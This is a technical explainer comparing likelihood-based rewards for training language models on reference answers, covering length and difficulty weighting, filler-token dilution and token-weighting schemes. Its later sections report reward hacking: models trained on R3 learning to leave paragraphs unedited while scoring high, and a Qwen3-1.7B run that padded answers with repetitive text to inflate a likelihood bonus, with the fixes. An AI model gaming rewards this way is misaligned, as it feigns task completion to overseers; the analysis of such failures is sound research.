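S weights every token equally, so the longer of the two references above, with 200 of the 205 tokens, gets 98% of the total weight. L gives each reference half the weight, so a token in the short reference counts 40 times as much as a token in the long one.

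Kwiatkowski and colleagues use the same distinction when they evaluate models. Their per-token score adds up the log-probabilities of all the answers in the dataset and divides by the total number of tokens:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}[n]}$$

Their per-answer score averages within each answer first and then over answers:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{n}\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

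Here π(y | x) is the probability of producing the reference, averaged over the traces the model might write. A few very long answers can dominate the first score, while many one-word answers can dominate the second. The reported perplexity is computed from the per-answer score, so it has the same weighting as the mean log-probability.

Dividing by n can also change the balance between the trace term and the answer term. It shrinks both together with a leave-one-out baseline, but only the answer term with group standardisation. For the 200-token reference, switching from S to L under GRPO while keeping an answer term would weaken the direct training on the reference by a factor of 200 and leave the training of the traces unchanged.

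For the mean token probability, the weights p_t/n add up to M. Its answer term therefore gives roughly equal weight to answers the model predicts about equally well, and less weight to answers the model predicts badly.

### Easy and hard prompts

The formulas also differ in how they treat prompts of the same reference length but unequal difficulty. The sequence probability P and its logarithm have gradients that point in the same direction but differ in size:

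$$\nabla P=P\,\nabla\log P$$

Suppose the reference answer has a probability of 0.2 after one trace and 0.4 after another, while for a harder prompt the two probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0004. The better trace doubles the probability for both prompts. With P as the reward, the leave-one-out advantages are ±0.2 for the first prompt and ±0.0002 for the second, so the easier prompt's advantages are 1,000 times as large. With the summed log-probability, the advantages are ±0.69 for both prompts.

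VeriFree's answer term also has a weight of P, so a prompt with a low sequence probability receives little training of either kind.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this weighting for ordinary checkers. Let p be the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly, averaged over traces. Several training methods then have an average gradient of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[w(p)\,\nabla p\big]$$

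The objectives differ only in the weight w(p). *RL2ML* (2026) also gives this weight as 1 for the expected reward and 1/p for the logarithm of p. These results apply to VeriFree because its expected reward equals the probability of an exact match.

The size of a prompt's update depends on both the weight and ∇p, which itself varies with p. In the simplest case, a single logit controls the chance of success, and the derivative of p with respect to that logit is p(1−p). The table shows the resulting update to the logit. Its third column is for a 0-or-1 checker with group standardisation and a large group.

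| Chance of success | Expected reward | Standardised 0/1 reward | Logarithm of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The expected reward gives the largest updates to prompts that the model gets right about half the time, and very small updates to those it almost never or almost always gets right. The logarithm gives the largest updates to the prompts with the lowest chance of success. For these hardest prompts, standardisation gives updates between the two in size.

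Either weighting can be defended. If the goal is to maximise the share of correct answers, raising the probability of success from 0.50 to 0.60 should count 100 times as much as raising it from 0.001 to 0.002, as it does under expected reward. Under the logarithm, the second increase counts for more because it doubles the probability. This helps if the model has most to learn from hard prompts, but wrong references also have very low probabilities, so they receive large updates too. Zhou and colleagues suggest noisy data as one possible reason why JEPO did badly on their questions from the web.

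With a 0/1 checker, a finite group cannot deliver the full weight of 1/p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* expands the logarithm in terms of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The paper's method, MaxRL, averages the gradient over the successful traces instead of over all of them, and with N traces this gives exactly the first N terms. Since the gradient of pass@k is k(1−p)^{k−1}∇p, the weight is

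$$w(p)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-p)^{k-1}=\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

For p = 0.01 and eight traces, the weight is 7.7 instead of 100, because 92% of such groups contain no success and contribute nothing. In code, the change divides the advantages by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. The paper reports better results than both RLOO and GRPO in every setting tested. *ANCORA* (2026) also divides by the mean and reports no large or consistent difference from dividing by the standard deviation, though only in early runs that were not a controlled comparison.

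The model assigns the reference answer some probability after every trace, so a group's mean reference-answer reward is positive and can be used as a divisor even when no sampled answer in the group is correct.

### Sequence probabilities that vanish

Long references make the difficulty weighting extreme. If a model gives each of 200 reference tokens a probability of 0.8, the sequence probability is

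$$0.8^{200}\approx 4\times10^{-20}$$

If the model assigns each reference token a probability of 0.8, a six-token reference has a sequence probability of 0.26, and a 200-token reference has one of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. With a leave-one-out baseline, the short reference would outweigh the long one by a factor of more than 10¹⁸, although the model predicts both equally well per token. To have an even chance of reproducing all 200 tokens exactly, the model would need an average token probability of about 0.997.

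Real references can be much harder than this. On a dataset of mathematical proofs, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured an average log-probability of −1.29 per token for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 before training. At that rate, a 200-token proof has a sequence probability of about 10⁻¹¹², which rounds to zero as an ordinary 32-bit number. They expected the sequence probability to produce no learning in such cases. Yang and colleagues also consider log-probabilities more practical for long references.

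VeriFree was therefore well suited to short answers. Zhou and colleagues kept only training examples whose references had fewer than seven tokens, then used a large language model to remove low-quality examples, which left about 61,000. They say they selected examples this way to improve the quality of the data and reduce its size. Yu and colleagues interpret the length cut-off as a way to keep the reward stable, and object that it limits the diversity of the data.

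Zhou and colleagues later trained on a dataset that included longer references, and the model still did well on three multiple-choice benchmarks. This shows that including some long references does no great harm. It is weaker evidence that the model learned from them, because the sequence probability gives nearly all the weight in a mixed dataset to the short references.

Standardising within each group would enlarge even a reward of 10⁻²⁰, but it runs into difficulty because sequence probabilities for a long reference usually differ by large factors. Suppose eight traces have summed log-probabilities of −45, −48 and so on down to −66. Each is 3 nats lower than the one before, a difference of only 0.015 nats per token for a 200-token reference.

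| Trace | Summed log-probability | Geometric mean of the token probabilities | Advantage from P | Advantage from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | −45 | 0.80 | +2.64 | +1.53 |
| Second | −48 | 0.79 | −0.25 | +1.09 |
| Third | −51 | 0.77 | −0.39 | +0.65 |
| Fourth | −54 | 0.76 | −0.40 | +0.22 |
| Worst | −66 | 0.72 | −0.40 | −1.53 |

The second-best trace is almost as good per token as the best, but its sequence probability P is 20 times smaller. Training on P therefore makes this trace and the six ranked below it less likely.

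In the limit, one trace has a reward of P and the others have practically nothing. The group's mean is then P/G and its standard deviation is P√(G−1)/G, so the advantage of the best trace is

$$\frac{P-P/G}{P\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\sqrt{G-1}$$

The best trace in a group of G has an advantage of √(G−1), and each of the others has −1/√(G−1). For a group of eight, these are 2.65 and −0.38, the same as when NOVER rewards only the top-ranked trace. For a group of 32, they are 5.57 and −0.18. Implementations that use the sample standard deviation get slightly smaller magnitudes. For long references, the best trace's lead may come more from chance variation in unimportant tokens than from better reasoning.

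With ε = 10⁻⁶, the constant in the denominator reduces the advantage of the best trace in the table from 2.64 to about 10⁻¹⁴, so the prompt has no effect on training. When each token has a probability of 0.8, the sequence probability falls to 10⁻⁶ at about 62 tokens. The constant hardly matters for references much shorter than this, but it removes the signal from much longer ones. Two implementations of the same reward can therefore behave in opposite ways on long references, depending on how they handle this constant.

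The averaged rewards avoid the problem. If each of 200 tokens has probability 0.8, the mean token probability and the n-th root of P are both 0.8, the same as for six tokens.

### The log of the group mean

JEPO's group reward, the logarithm of a prompt's mean sequence probability, combines features of the probability and the logarithm. To find the advantage of trace i, Tang and colleagues subtract the same quantity computed without that trace. Write P̄ for the mean over all G traces and P̄₋ᵢ for the mean over the others:

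$$A_i=\log\bar P-\log\bar P_{-i}=\log\!\left(1+\frac{P_i-\bar P_{-i}}{G\,\bar P_{-i}}\right)$$

When the fraction is small, the logarithm is close to the fraction itself:

$$A_i\approx\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{P_i-\bar P_{-i}}{\bar P_{-i}}$$

The numerator is VeriFree's leave-one-out advantage. JEPO divides it by the prompt's typical sequence probability, which is close to what MaxRL does with a checker. (The factor 1/G appears because the reward belongs to the whole group. Tang and colleagues compensate for it in their derivation by summing the traces' gradients instead of averaging them.) JEPO's group reward is therefore essentially a probability reward rescaled for each prompt.

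If four traces have sequence probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, VeriFree's advantages are −0.27, −0.13, 0 and 0.40, and JEPO's are −0.20, −0.11, 0 and 0.41. If all four probabilities were 10²⁰ times smaller, VeriFree's advantages would shrink by the same factor but JEPO's would not change, so difficult prompts and long references keep their influence under JEPO.

Under the exact formula, the lowest possible advantage is log(1−1/G), or −0.29 for four traces, which a trace gets when it gives the reference no probability. There is no upper limit on the advantage of a trace that is much better than the rest.

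Traces in the same group still compete after the prompt is rescaled. For four traces with summed log-probabilities of −45, −48, −51 and −54, JEPO's advantages are 2.71, −0.24, −0.29 and −0.29, so again only the best trace becomes more likely. The answer term's weights add up to 1 however improbable the reference is, but 95% of that total is also on the best trace.

Tang and colleagues then divide these advantages by the standard deviation and clip them. They consider the division especially important because JEPO's raw advantages vary more widely than those from a 0/1 reward. In the last example, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the best trace an advantage of 2.10, which clipping reduces to 1. The other three keep about −0.2 each. Dividing by a within-group standard deviation would also remove the scale of P without JEPO's logarithm. With that division, the logarithm affects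 the trace term only through its curvature, though it still rescales the answer term.

They also warn against dividing the log-probabilities by the reference length before averaging, and report that JEPO does not work well on proofs if one does. Their explanation is that the method is supposed to make the reference more probable, and that dividing by a large n can change the objective considerably. Group standardisation cannot undo the division in this case, because it takes place inside the average:

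$$\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{S_i/n}=\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}P_i^{1/n}$$

In the example with four traces and 200 tokens, the n-th roots are nearly equal, so each trace's share of the answer term would lie between 24% and 26%, instead of 95% for the best one. The group reward would almost equal the plain average of the mean log-probabilities, and its answer term would be 200 times weaker. This weakness may explain the failure on proofs, since Tang and colleagues found a strong answer term important for long references.

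Tang and colleagues point out that, for a single prompt, the expected probability and its logarithm have the same maximum. A model that could reach the maximum on every prompt would be equally good under both objectives. The weighting matters because training stops before that point, and because improving on one prompt can make the model worse on another.

### Filtering prompts by spread

RLPR also discards groups whose rewards have a small standard deviation, so those prompts contribute nothing to the update. Yu and colleagues adapted this filter from training with answer checkers, where it is common to drop prompts that the model always or never gets right. A continuous reward has no clear line between right and wrong, but because RLPR's rewards lie between 0 and 1, a group whose traces all score near 0 or all score near 1 must have a small standard deviation. The threshold moves during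 training because the typical standard deviation changes as the model learns.

After standardisation, prompts above the threshold have full-sized advantages and those below it have none. With a leave-one-out baseline, a prompt's influence instead declines gradually as its rewards move closer together.

The filter also makes updates depend on reference length again, even though group standardisation cancels the division by length in GRPO's advantages. Suppose half the traces in a group raise two reference tokens from 0.30 to 0.82. The standard deviation of the mean token probability is then 0.10 for a 5-token reference but only 0.0026 for a 200-token one. With a threshold of 0.05, the trainer keeps the first prompt and discards the second, although the reasoning has the same effect on the same number of tokens. If the filter used the sum of the token probabilities, both groups would have a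 standard deviation of 0.52.

Prompts that need no reasoning also tend to drop out. RLPR subtracts the score that the reference gets without a trace. If that score is 0.95, a trace can receive a reward of at most 0.05, and the standard deviation of the group's rewards cannot exceed 0.025.

The filter seems to help overall. When Yu and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 52.5% on TheoremQA, a set of science questions that require theorems, and from 56.5% to 55.1% on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark. They did not report the reference lengths of the discarded prompts, so it is unclear how often the filter removes long references that the model could have learned from.

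## What do predictable filler tokens do to the reward?

A filler token is a reference token whose probability hardly depends on the quality of the reasoning, such as a closing bracket or the "of" in "speed of light". Decisive tokens, such as the number at the end of a calculation, have probabilities that change markedly with the reasoning. Long references consist mostly of filler. A filler token has little effect on training if its probability is the same after every trace. But small differences between traces add noise to the reward, and the noise from hundreds of filler tokens can obscure the effect of the decisive ones.

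### Filler with a constant probability

Suppose a reference has 20 filler tokens, each with probability 0.99 after any trace, and one decisive token with probability 0.1 after a bad trace and 0.9 after a good one.

| Reward | Bad trace | Good trace | Gap | Gap without the filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.948 | 0.986 | 0.038 | 0.80 |
| Summed log-probability | −2.50 | −0.31 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
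| Mean log-probability | −0.119 | −0.015 | 0.105 | 2.20 |
| Sequence probability | 0.082 | 0.736 | 0.654 | 0.80 |

The filler raises the mean token probability M to about 0.95 even after the bad trace, where the model would get the decisive token wrong nine times out of ten. A high mean is therefore weak evidence that the model knows the answer. The filler also shrinks the gap in M between the two traces from 0.80 to 0.038. The gap in the summed log-probability S stays at ln 9, or 2.20, because the filler adds −0.20 to S for both traces.

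Group standardisation undoes the shrinkage. Write C for the total probability of the filler tokens and D_i for the total probability of the decisive tokens after trace i:

$$M_i=\frac{C+D_i}{n}$$

Subtracting the group's mean removes C, and dividing by its standard deviation removes n, so the advantages are exactly those the decisive tokens would produce on their own. Constant filler also drops out of S and the sequence probability P, as does any word that is equally improbable in every sample. A leave-one-out baseline doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the smaller gap in M produces a smaller update.

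The n-th root of P behaves differently because filler changes the spacing of the rewards. Take three traces that give the decisive token probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Without filler, the standardised advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With the 20 filler tokens, they become −1.36, 0.35 and 1.01, while the summed log-probability S gives −1.37, 0.37 and 1.00. In a long reference full of filler, the n-th root gives nearly the same advantages as S because a high root of P is nearly linear in log P.

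### Filler that fluctuates

The probability of a real filler token varies between traces. The same word might have a probability of 0.97 after one trace and 0.99 after another, for no reason that matters. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty et al., 2025) derives how quickly such fluctuations obscure the signal from a single decisive token. Its method, DRO, uses GRPO, so the derivation concerns the standardised advantage.

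Suppose that after one trace the decisive token's probability is δ above its average for the group. This raises the mean over n tokens by

$$\frac{\delta}{n}$$

The advantage divides this by the standard deviation of the mean. If the tokens fluctuate independently, their variances add up. With a variance of σ∗² for the decisive token and σ₀² for each filler token,

$$\operatorname{Var}(M)=\frac{\sigma_*^2+(n-1)\,\sigma_0^2}{n^2}\approx\frac{\sigma_0^2}{n}\quad\text{for large } n$$

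The standard deviation is therefore about σ₀/√n, and the decisive token contributes

$$\frac{\delta/n}{\sigma_0/\sqrt n}=\frac{\delta}{\sigma_0\sqrt n}$$

to the advantage. A reference 100 times longer reduces this contribution by a factor of 10.

Independent fluctuations partly cancel in the average, but correlated ones don't. A trace written in a chatty style might make every word of a formal reference slightly less likely, for example. If each pair of filler tokens has a correlation of ρ > 0, the variance of the mean approaches a floor instead of falling towards zero:

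$$\operatorname{Var}(M)=\sigma_0^2\left(\frac1n+\rho\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\right)\to\rho\,\sigma_0^2$$

The decisive token still moves the mean by only δ/n, so its contribution becomes

$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\rho}\;n}$$

and a reference 100 times longer now reduces it by a factor of 100.

The noise comes from including the filler tokens in the reward. Replacing the mean with a sum does not reduce it, because standardisation cancels the division by n.

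The approximation for large n leaves out the decisive token's own variance, which matters in shorter references. Including that variance gives the correlation between the advantage and the decisive token's probability. The table assumes that this probability is 0.1 after half the traces and 0.9 after the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4. It also assumes that each filler token's probability has a standard deviation of 0.02.

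| Filler tokens | Correlation, independent filler | Correlation, filler with ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

With 20 filler tokens, the advantage closely follows the decisive token whether the filler tokens fluctuate independently or are mildly correlated. With 1,000, it still contains a usable signal if they fluctuate independently, but almost none if they are even mildly correlated. Of the datasets Xu and colleagues use, dilution should therefore matter little for the financial questions in FinQA, where the average reference has 6 tokens. It could matter a great deal for the contract-review dataset ContractNLI, where the average is 1,204.

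The derivation assumes that the number of decisive tokens stays fixed as the reference grows. If 2% of the tokens were decisive at every length, and their log-probabilities rose and fell together, their combined effect would grow in proportion to n, which is faster than independent noise and as fast as correlated noise. Longer references would then do harm only if a smaller share of their tokens were decisive.

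That share may well fall, because the model conditions on earlier reference tokens when it predicts later ones. Once a reference has stated a number, the model can easily predict a second mention after any trace, so the repetition is filler. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that this dependence leaves fewer tokens with independent information.

The size of δ may also change. Kao and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for their finding that rewards bunch together as traces lengthen. They split the log-ratio of the reference's probabilities after two traces into a part that depends only on the traces' lengths and a remainder specific to each trace. They prove that as the range of lengths grows, the ratio becomes increasingly likely to be close to 1 for traces of similar length. However, the proof assumes that the difference between the remainders vanishes, and for traces of equal length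 that difference is the whole log-ratio, so their measurements are better evidence than the proof. If longer reasoning does reduce δ while the filler's log-probabilities keep fluctuating, the noise can outweigh δ even when the reference is short.

### Logarithms and improbable style tokens

Logarithms and probabilities treat predictable filler almost identically. Near p = 1,

$$\log p=(p-1)-\frac{(p-1)^2}{2}+\dots\approx p-1$$

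When a token's probability p is close to 1, its log-probability is close to p − 1. At p = 0.99, for example, the two values are −0.01005 and −0.01. A filler token that moves from 0.97 to 0.99 thus gains about 0.020 in both probability and log-probability, while the decisive token's move from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.8 in probability and 2.2 in log-probability. If all the filler were highly predictable, it would therefore dilute the decisive token's signal less when the reward uses the logarithm. With 400 independent filler tokens, the correlation in the table would be about 0.94 instead of 0.71.

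The probability and log scales treat improbable tokens differently. References often contain words or formatting that the model would hardly ever generate, such as an unusual synonym or a different list style. Xu and colleagues found that log-probabilities for such tokens can range from about −4 to −25. That range spans less than 0.02 in probability but 21 nats in log-probability, almost ten times the difference between the good trace and the bad one. A single style token can therefore outweigh the decisive token in S or L, while in M it has about as much effect as one ordinary filler token.

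### A simulation and a revised paragraph

Xu and colleagues estimated how common decisive tokens are by examining tens of prompts from their four datasets. They judged the quality of each sampled trace and answer by hand, then looked for reference tokens whose probabilities varied in line with that quality and noticeably more than the rest. These "reasoning-reflective" tokens, as they call them, typically made up about 2–3% of the tokens, and often less than 1% in ContractNLI. References in ParaRev, their paragraph-revision dataset, average 258 tokens, so 2–3% would be five to eight tokens.

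A simulation based on these observations drew each token's probability from a normal distribution with a realistic mean and spread, for groups of 16 traces and references of 25 to 750 tokens. It ran 5,000 trials per setting to measure how well the advantages correlated with the standardised probabilities of the decisive tokens. The mean log-probability had the lowest correlation, mainly because of improbable style tokens. The mean token probability did better but was still diluted. DRO's reward, R3, had the highest correlation, and its lead was clearest when fewer than 10% of the tokens were decisive.

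This supports the arithmetic of dilution, but it is weaker evidence for R3, which finds informative tokens by their spread, because the simulation assumes that the tokens with the largest spread are the informative ones. The simulated decisive tokens also move together, which Xu and colleagues say they chose to get cleaner curves. They expect plain averages to do even worse without this correlation, and the formulas support this, because decisive tokens that move together stand out more from the noise.

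Their example from real data comes from ParaRev, where the model revises a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. They sampled 16 outputs for one prompt and ranked them by hand. One trace correctly worked out that the overview in Section 4 had moved earlier and adjusted the paragraph to match, though it left out the section numbers. Another trace gave up. The plain sum of log-probabilities scored the second trace higher because the first made the reference token "2" less likely. R3 restored the correct order by giving more weight to "gives", "existing" and a full stop, three tokens whose probabilities varied a lot across the group.

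None of those three would look important to a reader, which is a good reason to find decisive tokens by measurement instead of by meaning. The example is less useful as evidence of dilution, because the ranking went wrong when the low probability of one token, "2", had a large effect on a log scale. That low probability also reflected a real, if minor, omission in the better trace.

### Subtracting the score without a trace

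RLPR, the method of Yu and colleagues, deals with filler by subtraction. With r for the mean token probability after a trace and r′ for the same quantity without one, the reward is

$$\hat r=\operatorname{clip}(r-r',\,0,\,1)$$

Yu and colleagues describe this as removing a bias that comes from the question and the reference answer. Constant filler is a clear source of such bias, since it raises r and r′ equally.

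Within a group, however, r′ is the same for every trace, so subtracting it does not change the advantages. Only the clipping can change them. The upper limit never takes effect, because r − r′ cannot exceed 1. The lower limit gives a reward of 0 to every trace that scores worse than using no trace.

In the 21-token example, suppose the decisive token has a probability of 0.3 without a trace.

| Decisive token after the trace | r − r′ | Clipped reward | Advantage without clipping | Advantage with clipping |
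|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.010 | 0 | −1.04 | −0.82 |
| 0.2 | −0.005 | 0 | −0.72 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | +0.010 | 0.010 | +0.24 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.029 | 0.029 | +1.53 | +1.63 |

Clipping gives the two harmful traces the same reward. It also raises the group's average, so the third trace gets no advantage even though it helped. If every trace in a group did worse than no trace, all the rewards would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from that prompt. Noise from fluctuating filler remains in the reward, because r′ is a fixed number and subtracting it cannot remove noise that differs from trace to trace.

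When Yu and colleagues trained without the subtraction, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 52.7% on TheoremQA and from 56.5% to 54.1% on Minerva. Their explanation, a bias shared by all traces, cannot account for this drop because RLPR uses GRPO. The gain from the subtraction must come from the clipping, including its effect on which prompts pass RLPR's filter, or from chance differences between training runs. Each score averages two evaluations of the same model, which reduces sampling noise but not differences between training runs.

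### Weighting tokens by how much they vary

DRO instead gives more weight to the tokens that vary. For each reference token t, the trainer computes σ_t, the standard deviation of the token's probability across the traces in the group. Write p_{i,t} for the probability of that token after trace i. The reward for the trace is then

$$r_i=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{e^{\omega\sigma_t}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{\omega\sigma_k}}\;\operatorname{clip}(p_{i,t},\,\lambda_{\text{low}},\,\lambda_{\text{high}})$$

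The fractions are weights that add up to 1, and the constant ω sets how much extra weight variable tokens get. With ω = 0, the formula is an ordinary average of clipped probabilities. Xu and colleagues use values between 1 and 2, with clipping limits of roughly 0.05 and 0.85. They treat the reward as a fixed number, so DRO has no answer term.

Clipping makes fluctuating filler constant. A token whose probability moves between 0.93 and 0.99 counts as 0.85 after every trace, and standardisation then removes it. An unwanted style token that moves between almost zero and 0.02 counts as 0.05 every time. The gap for the decisive token in the example narrows only from 0.80 to 0.75. However, the reward also ignores real progress outside the limits. If better reasoning raises the probability of a difficult word from 0.001 to 0.04, that gain adds nothing to the reward.

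The weighting appears surprisingly weak. A probability's standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, so with ω = 2 a token can get at most e (about 2.7) times the weight of a constant token. The decisive token in the example, with a standard deviation of 0.4, gets 10% of the total weight instead of 4.8%. Among 1,000 filler tokens, its share would rise only from 0.10% to 0.22%. Xu and colleagues report that ω above 4 concentrates the weight on a tiny subset of tokens, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Their code may measure the spread on a wider scale, such as log-probabilities, which their paragraph-revision example uses.

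They also measured the effects of clipping and weighting separately. On ParaRev, an AI judge preferred the output of the model trained with plain averaging to the original model's in 54.3% of comparisons. Clipping raised this to 55.1%, and adding the weights raised it to 57.8%. On medical questions, the figures were 52.3%, 53.4% and 54.2%. Weighting therefore accounted for most of the gain in paragraph revision, while clipping contributed slightly more in medicine. On FinQA's short answers, which contain little filler, all three versions scored within half a point of one another.

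DRO uses the same variation to choose prompts. Before training, it scores each prompt by averaging σ_t over the 10% of reference tokens that vary most. It keeps the top-scoring prompts and a few hard cases, which together made up 18% of ParaRev. Averaging over only the most variable tokens makes groups with decisive tokens easier to spot. Suppose two tokens in a 200-token reference have a standard deviation of 0.26 and the others 0.01. The average over all tokens is 0.0125, close to the 0.01 of a group with no decisive tokens, but the average over the top 20 is 0.035.

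Added to R3, a filter that averaged over all tokens raised the ParaRev win rate from 57.8% to 58.6%, and the selective version raised it to 59.8%. On medical questions, the corresponding rates were 54.2%, 55.2% and 55.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute the all-token average to RLPR, but RLPR's filter uses the spread of the finished reward, in which independent fluctuations have already partly cancelled out.

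### Weighting tokens by how hard they are

Wang and colleagues choose their weights before looking at any trace. Their method, Native Reasoning Training, asks how hard each reference token is to predict without reasoning. Let b_t be the probability of token t after an empty trace. The reward is a weighted sum of the token probabilities,

$$R(z)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t\propto\frac{1}{b_t}\quad\text{or}\quad w_t\propto-\log b_t$$

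The trainer then subtracts the empty trace's score, then clips and standardises the result, much as in RLPR. Both schemes favour difficult tokens, but they treat filler and style tokens very differently.

| Token | Probability without a trace | Weight 1/b | Weight −log b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.010 |
| Decisive | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Improbable style token | 0.001 | 1,000 | 6.9 |

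Under 1/b, the decisive token has about three times the weight of a filler token. Under −log b, it has 120 times the weight, so the filler barely counts. The two weightings differ just as much for very unlikely tokens. When a style token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, it adds 1.0 to the reward under 1/b, half as much as the decisive token adds when its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.9. Under −log b, the style token adds only about 1% as much as the decisive token.

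The slope of log p at p = b is 1/b, so the 1/b scheme and the summed log-probability respond equally to small changes from the empty-trace baseline. This is why the 1/b scheme is also sensitive to improbable tokens. For large improvements it is even more sensitive than the logarithm. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 adds 499 to the weighted sum but only 6.2 to S.

In training, −log b had a higher average than 1/b over nine benchmarks on both Llama models that Wang and colleagues tested, by 1.9 points on the 3-billion-parameter model and 2.9 on the 8-billion one. On Mistral 7B, 1/b was ahead by 0.4 points. These results lean towards −log b, which is less exposed to filler and style tokens, but they cover too few models to be conclusive.

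Wang and colleagues argue that the mean token probability fails because easy tokens dominate it, so even a trivial or empty trace earns a high reward. Constant filler cannot have this effect in the trace term, because standardisation removes its contribution. The argument is stronger for the answer term, which standardisation does not affect. Training on the mean token probability raises each reference token's logit in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. With 20 filler tokens at 0.99 and the decisive token at 0.1, the filler receives 69% of the total increase, compared with about 2% under −log b.

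They also measured which tokens had improved, sorting the reference tokens by how uncertain an ordinary fine-tuned model was about them. Most tokens were easy, but the model was very uncertain about a long tail of them. For the most uncertain tokens, the 1/b scheme raised the probability by up to 15% relative to the fine-tuned model, while the plain arithmetic and geometric means gave negligible gains or did slightly worse than that model. The weights clearly direct learning towards difficult tokens, but we can't tell from this how much of the gain came from better reasoning, because the answer term trains the model on those tokens directly.

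A token can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the reasoning. An unusual synonym, for example, is hard to predict without a trace and may remain so after any trace. If its probability stays constant across traces, its large weight does no harm, but if the probability fluctuates, the weight amplifies the noise. DRO's weights avoid part of this problem because they measure how much each token's probability varies, but they have a similar weakness.

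### Variation without better reasoning

A token's probability can vary widely between traces for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. For example, one trace may use the reference's wording while another uses a synonym. R3 gives extra weight to tokens whose probability varies, whatever the cause, and rewards any trace that makes them more likely, including one that guesses the right number after faulty steps. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that R3 can reward flawed reasoning in this way.

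R3 does not depend on a clean separation between reasoning and answer. In one test, the researchers scored the reference after the model's whole output, including its own answer, instead of after the trace alone. Win rates barely changed, from 57.8% with the trace alone to 57.5% with the whole output on ParaRev, and from 54.2% to 54.3% on medical questions. They conclude that R3 measures how much the sampled text as a whole makes the reference more likely. The method can therefore be used with models that do not mark where their reasoning ends, but a high score may not reflect the reasoning.

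A more serious failure occurred on ParaRev, where the model trained with R3 alone sometimes learned to leave the paragraph unchanged while still receiving high rewards. In one such run, its outputs became far less varied after a brief period of exploration. Xu and colleagues explain that if the model does not find useful edits, avoiding changes is the safest way to keep the reference probable. Standardisation turned small differences in reward into full-sized advantages, even in a group where no output made a meaningful revision.

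The remedy is to check the answers themselves. The original model writes a list of yes-or-no requirements for each prompt, and the trainer confirms that the reference satisfies them. The trainer then skips a group of outputs if any requirement is met by none of them, or if any output in the top quarter by R3 meets fewer than 60% of the requirements. This rejected about 20% of groups on ParaRev. Adding the same judgments to the R3 reward did not prevent the collapse, because groups without a useful answer still influenced training.

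The weighting may also make training less stable when a group contains little real variation. Without the checks and the prompt filter, performance eventually collapsed with both the mean token probability and R3, slightly earlier with R3. Xu and colleagues suggest that R3's weights can amplify small differences between rewards in a group.

### Padding

A model cannot add filler to a fixed reference, because the dataset determines the words and the model can only change how probable they are. It can add filler when the reward depends on the likelihood of its own text. Suppose a 20-token response has a mean log-probability of −1.5. Adding 80 highly predictable tokens, each at −0.05, raises the mean to −0.34 but lowers the sum from −30 to −34. A summed reward would therefore discourage this padding, but it would also discourage any useful addition.

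Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, observed this kind of inflation in an experiment published in October 2026. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests with constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The program's score was the main reward. If it was positive, the response also earned a bonus of

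$$0.1\times\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})\right)$$

where a is the model's response, |a| its length in tokens, x the request without the constraints, and π_ref a frozen copy of the original model. The exponential is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The bonus was supposed to keep responses relevant to the request, because a program that checks only constraints gives full marks to an answer with no content.

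| Model | Mean log-likelihood | Response quality (1–10) | Length in tokens | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1.50 | 3.98 | 485 | 22.2% |
| Program's score only | −5.91 | 2.16 | 152 | 41.4% |
| With the likelihood bonus | −0.68 | 1.91 | 1,677 | 36.8% |

An AI judge rated the quality. With the bonus, the model's responses became repetitive, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Training on the program's score reduced quality almost as much, so the likelihood reward alone did not cause the drop. The bonus changed how responses failed, from short and improbable to long and highly predictable.

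Yoon and colleagues fixed this by limiting how much likelihood the trainer rewards. They had the original model answer each request once with the constraints and once without them, and used the mean log-likelihoods of the two answers as lower and upper bounds. A response between the bounds earns a fixed bonus if it satisfies at least one constraint, and a response above the upper bound earns nothing. Quality stayed at 4.01 and length at 550 tokens, while the share of constraints satisfied rose to 28.8%. When they removed only the upper bound, quality fell to 3.51 and length grew to 780 tokens.

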